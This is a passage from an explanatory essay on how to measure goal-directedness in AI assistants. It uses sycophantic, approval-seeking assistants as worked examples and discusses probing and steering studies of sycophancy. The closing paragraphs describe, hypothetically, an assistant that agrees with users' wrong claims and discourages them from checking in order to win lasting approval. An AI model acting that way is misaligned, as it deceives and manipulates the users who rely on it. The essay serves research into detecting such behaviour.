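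The intentional stance and the causal definition also differ on the approval-seeking assistant, because the intentional stance gives a degree and the causal definition gives a yes or no. A weaker version of the assistant might agree with 60% of wrong claims when users like agreement and will see the answer, and with 55% otherwise. The causal definition would still classify it as an agent, because users' tastes affect its answers only when those tastes matter. Its MEG score with users who like correction would be 0.063, much closer to the fixed-rule assistant's 0.046 than to the approval-seeking assistant's 0.368.

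### What remains once the system and goal are fixed

Suppose everyone agrees to test only the deployed model, not the process that trained it, for the goal of user approval. This settles the dispute over the boundary, because the assistant alone and the assistant with its training are different systems. It also settles the dispute over variables, provided that the testers measure approval directly. If they also agree on a list of conditions, they no longer have to argue about which disturbances count. They can convert a degree of goal-directedness into a yes or no by choosing a threshold, although any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

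Some disagreement would remain even if each criterion used the approval-seeking assistant's answers from every condition, including answers that users will not see. The causal definition would still classify the assistant as an agent, even if the answers came from a stored list. The compression criterion would not classify it as an agent, because the rule with three numbers is shorter than the goal. Adding many more kinds of user would bring the two verdicts closer together.

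The predictive and causal criteria also give different verdicts on the program that prints "You are right" in reply to everything. If half its users like agreement and half like correction, it wins approval 75% of the time and scores 0.131. The approval-seeking assistant scores 0.229 with the same users. By this measure, the program is more than half as directed towards approval as the assistant is, even though nothing could change its answer.

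### The case against objective measurement

A more radical explanation is that the criteria disagree because there is no objective quantity to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Different formal models may fit the same behaviour for different purposes.

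Part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument concerns how finely an observer specifies a goal. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want it now or later. In general, an observer has to distinguish a goal described by n conditions from one described by the same conditions plus one more. They doubt that anyone can do this outside toy examples, because it requires impractically precise definitions of the goals.

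The same problem arises with agreement, approval and continued use (the user coming back). The next table shows what an assistant with each goal should do about a wrong claim.

| User who makes the claim | Agreement | Approval | Continued use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes agreement and never checks | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Likes correction | Agree | Correct | Correct |
| Likes agreement, but checks later and leaves if the assistant was wrong | Agree | Agree | Correct |

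Most evidence about sycophancy comes from cases like the first row, where the goals cannot be told apart. A tester can use the other rows to determine whether a given assistant seeks approval or continued use. But an assistant that wants users to return might want all of them back or only those who pay, and testing it on a finite set of users cannot rule out every finer goal. This limits how precisely one can state the assistant's goal, but coarse comparisons are still possible.

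Scores are also hard to interpret when the system has no influence over the outcome. In a grid without cheese, a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one looking for cheese. MEG gives both a score of zero, which Rajcic and Søgaard point out is also the highest score any mouse could get there. Likewise, both example assistants score zero when users cannot see the answer because they have no opportunity to win approval, so the score is no evidence that they are indifferent to it.

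The formal models also treat the system under test as the only decision-maker. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the smell, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, so each mouse's best strategy depends on the other's. Methods for such cases exist, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Users also make decisions. If they learn that an assistant flatters everyone, its praise may stop pleasing them, and their approval will then depend on the assistant's whole policy as well as on the individual answer. The calculations for the example assistants do not account for this.

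Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions of their models and use them only where those assumptions fit. But they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several agents, where an observer can look at properties such as persistence without first deciding what a goal is.

Their conclusion seems too strong if it means that anyone's verdict is as good as anyone else's. The analyst is free to choose the diagram, but once they have specified it, along with the users and the policy, others can calculate and check the MEG score.

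### Choosing the variables

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this freedom in their own definition. An incomplete diagram can make a means look like the utility. For example, if the tester leaves out the reward, approval can look like the utility when it is a means to the reward. An incomplete diagram can also make an effect look like a decision. If it includes a user's mood but not the answer that changed it, their procedure may label the mood as a decision.

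The diagram's level of detail can matter just as much. Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward each action will bring. A detailed diagram shows these as two agents. The actor's goal is to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A coarser diagram shows one agent with an incentive to influence the world to get reward. Both diagrams are correct, but one that treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system has no such incentive.

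An assistant in training resembles the actor, and its reward model resembles the critic. The assistant adapts to the reward model's scores, and the reward model adapts to the raters' choices. An analyst who looks at only one of them could miss that together they adapt to what raters approve of.

Two rules should limit the choice of variables, however. Kenton and colleagues advise testers to include only variables that they know how to measure and change. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A tester who defines approval as the answer agreeing with the user breaks the second rule, because an answer that agrees with the user then always counts as approved.

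Verdicts that depend on a choice of variables can still support predictions. Suppose one tester's diagram ends with approval and another's continues to a thumbs-up button. The testers may disagree about the assistant's ultimate goal, but both predict that it will adapt when users' tastes change. Dennett defended a similar position with the example of Martians who can predict people's movements from physics alone. The Martians would not need to think of people as having beliefs, but the patterns that beliefs describe would still exist.

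### Prediction in new settings

Some AI safety researchers object that past success in predicting a system's behavior does not explain why the predictions should hold in a new setting. Many arguments about AI risk concern new settings. For instance, the two example assistants have the same record with ordinary users but would respond differently to a user who likes being corrected.

One reply is to require that a goal predict behaviour in settings the observer did not use to identify it. This is a better test, but passing it still leaves open what the system will do in settings nobody has tried. The causal test has the same weakness, since a stored list of responses can pass it. The observer can justify confidence about untested cases only with some reason to think that whatever produced the past behaviour will keep operating. That reason might come from how training shapes such systems,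 or from what happens inside the model.

### Looking inside a grid-world agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal states. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model could always see the whole grid.

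The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on grids seven squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids fifteen squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But it also picked up the key in 17% of attempts on a grid with no door, where the key had no use, and 75% of its mistaken moves there were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

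They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal state, and used them to reconstruct the model's apparent map of the grid, square by square. On grids eleven squares wide, a non-linear probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly. It tended to be imprecise about the positions of the model and the goal, but its best guesses were less than two squares off on average.

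A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the reconstructed map, in which case the mistake can be interpreted as the model pursuing its goal with a false belief. On average, 57.9% of the mistaken moves were right on the reconstructed map. Behaviour alone cannot provide this kind of evidence. The percentage is hard to interpret, though, because some mistakes will be right on an inaccurate map by luck. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did.

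Other probes tested for plans. The best one identified the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about the grid and 66.5% of the time afterward. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

A probe can read information that the model does not use, so the researchers also replaced the model's internal states with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the states in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. Replacing the states in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The study therefore shows that information about the goal is present, but not that the model acts on the map the probes reconstruct.

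Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this approach. Two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different internal mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Similarly, an assistant might pursue approval by detecting warm words, without representing approval itself.

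To support their argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier that saw only a network's weights could not tell which task the network had learned. This is weak evidence against studies like that of Arghal and colleagues, who read the changing internal states of one model as it worked on a task. The classifier's failure is unsurprising because networks can store the same solution in differently arranged weights, which makes their raw weights hard to compare.

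### What a study of approval would need

In a similar study of approval, the reaction the model expects from the user would take the place of the model's map. Existing probes do not measure that expectation. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, trains probes to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. Such a probe might work just as well on the fixed-rule assistant, because its internal state must also differ depending on whether it is about to give in.

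To probe for expected approval, researchers would need users with different tastes, including some who like being corrected. They could train the probe on these users' reactions and test it on users with unfamiliar tastes. The questions should be ones the model can answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* keeps only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the options. The study also required that the user's pressure change the answer. Only 12 usable examples remained for Gemma 2 9B in the pushback condition, so researchers should start with many questions.

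They could then examine the assistant's failures, as Arghal and colleagues did with mistaken moves. Suppose the assistant agrees with a user who dislikes agreement. If the probe indicates that the assistant predicted she would be pleased, its answer is consistent with seeking approval. If it predicted that she would be displeased and agreed anyway, the answer looks more like a habit. The study would also need a counterpart of the useless key, such as a thumbs-up button that the assistant has been told is disconnected.

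The most important step would be to intervene on the model's internals to change the reaction it expects, and see whether its answer changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used two controls that would be useful here. It reversed the order of the answer options to separate sycophancy from a general tendency to answer "Agree", and it compared its intervention with random ones of the same strength. In a study of approval, making the model expect thanks for a correction should make it agree less, which would not happen if the intervention merely encouraged agreement.

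Researchers can mistake agreement for approval-seeking. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared several directions for steering a model towards giving in. The most effective came from examples with added phrases such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree". A direction built this way may capture the language of agreement without revealing whom the model expects to please.

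Researchers would also have to repeat the study on several models, because results can differ between them. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy were closely aligned in Gemma 3 12B (cosine similarity 0.84), and each could steer the other behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, factual sycophancy changed by 22 percentage points when steered with its own direction and by 11 with the other, while opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with its own direction and by 19 with the other. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a negative result for two further models.

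If such a study succeeded, it could show whether a particular assistant chooses its answers by expected approval or from a stored list. The result would also give some reason to expect the same behaviour with new users. It would not settle which criterion is right, because someone who follows Dennett does not require any particular mechanism behind a goal.

### Properties the criteria leave out

Writers on AI safety often expect a goal-directed system to have five properties. Its possible goals are limited, so that not every behaviour counts as pursuing one. Its goal explains its behaviour better than a mechanical description does. It adapts to new circumstances, considers long-term consequences and pursues its goal efficiently.

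None of the four criteria covers all five properties. Compression penalises complicated goals and favours good explanations, but it does not require the system to adapt. Robustness and the causal definition require adaptation, but they do not require the goal to explain the system's behaviour better than a list of rules would. Under MEG, it is up to the analyst to limit the goals. The fixed-rule and approval-seeking assistants get mixed verdicts partly because they have some of these properties without the others.

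Efficiency is easily confused with ability. A poor chess player can want to win as much as a good one, and an assistant may want approval but misjudge what people like. MEG allows for incompetence, but a low score can still mean either weak motivation or poor judgement. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and others that first measures what a model can do, then how fully it uses that ability for a given goal. To apply this to approval, a tester could first ask the assistant which of two answers a particular user would prefer. If it predicts users' preferences well but does not give the answers they prefer, poor judgement does not explain its low score.

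None of the criteria requires foresight, so they do not distinguish an assistant that wants approval for its next answer from one that wants it for years. Suppose that agreeing with a user's wrong claim wins one approval now, but there is a 30% chance that she finds out and leaves. Correcting her wins no approval now, but she stays. If a user who stays gives h further approvals, agreeing yields an expected 1 + 0.7h approvals and correcting her yields h. The assistant does better by agreeing if it looks ahead to three further approvals, and by correcting her if it looks ahead to four.

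Foresight makes the assistant more honest in this example, but only as long as the assistant cannot affect whether the user finds out. If it could reduce the chance that she finds out to 10% by discouraging her from checking, agreeing with her would be worth 1 + 0.9h. An assistant that looked ahead to four further approvals would then do better by agreeing with her and discouraging her from checking.
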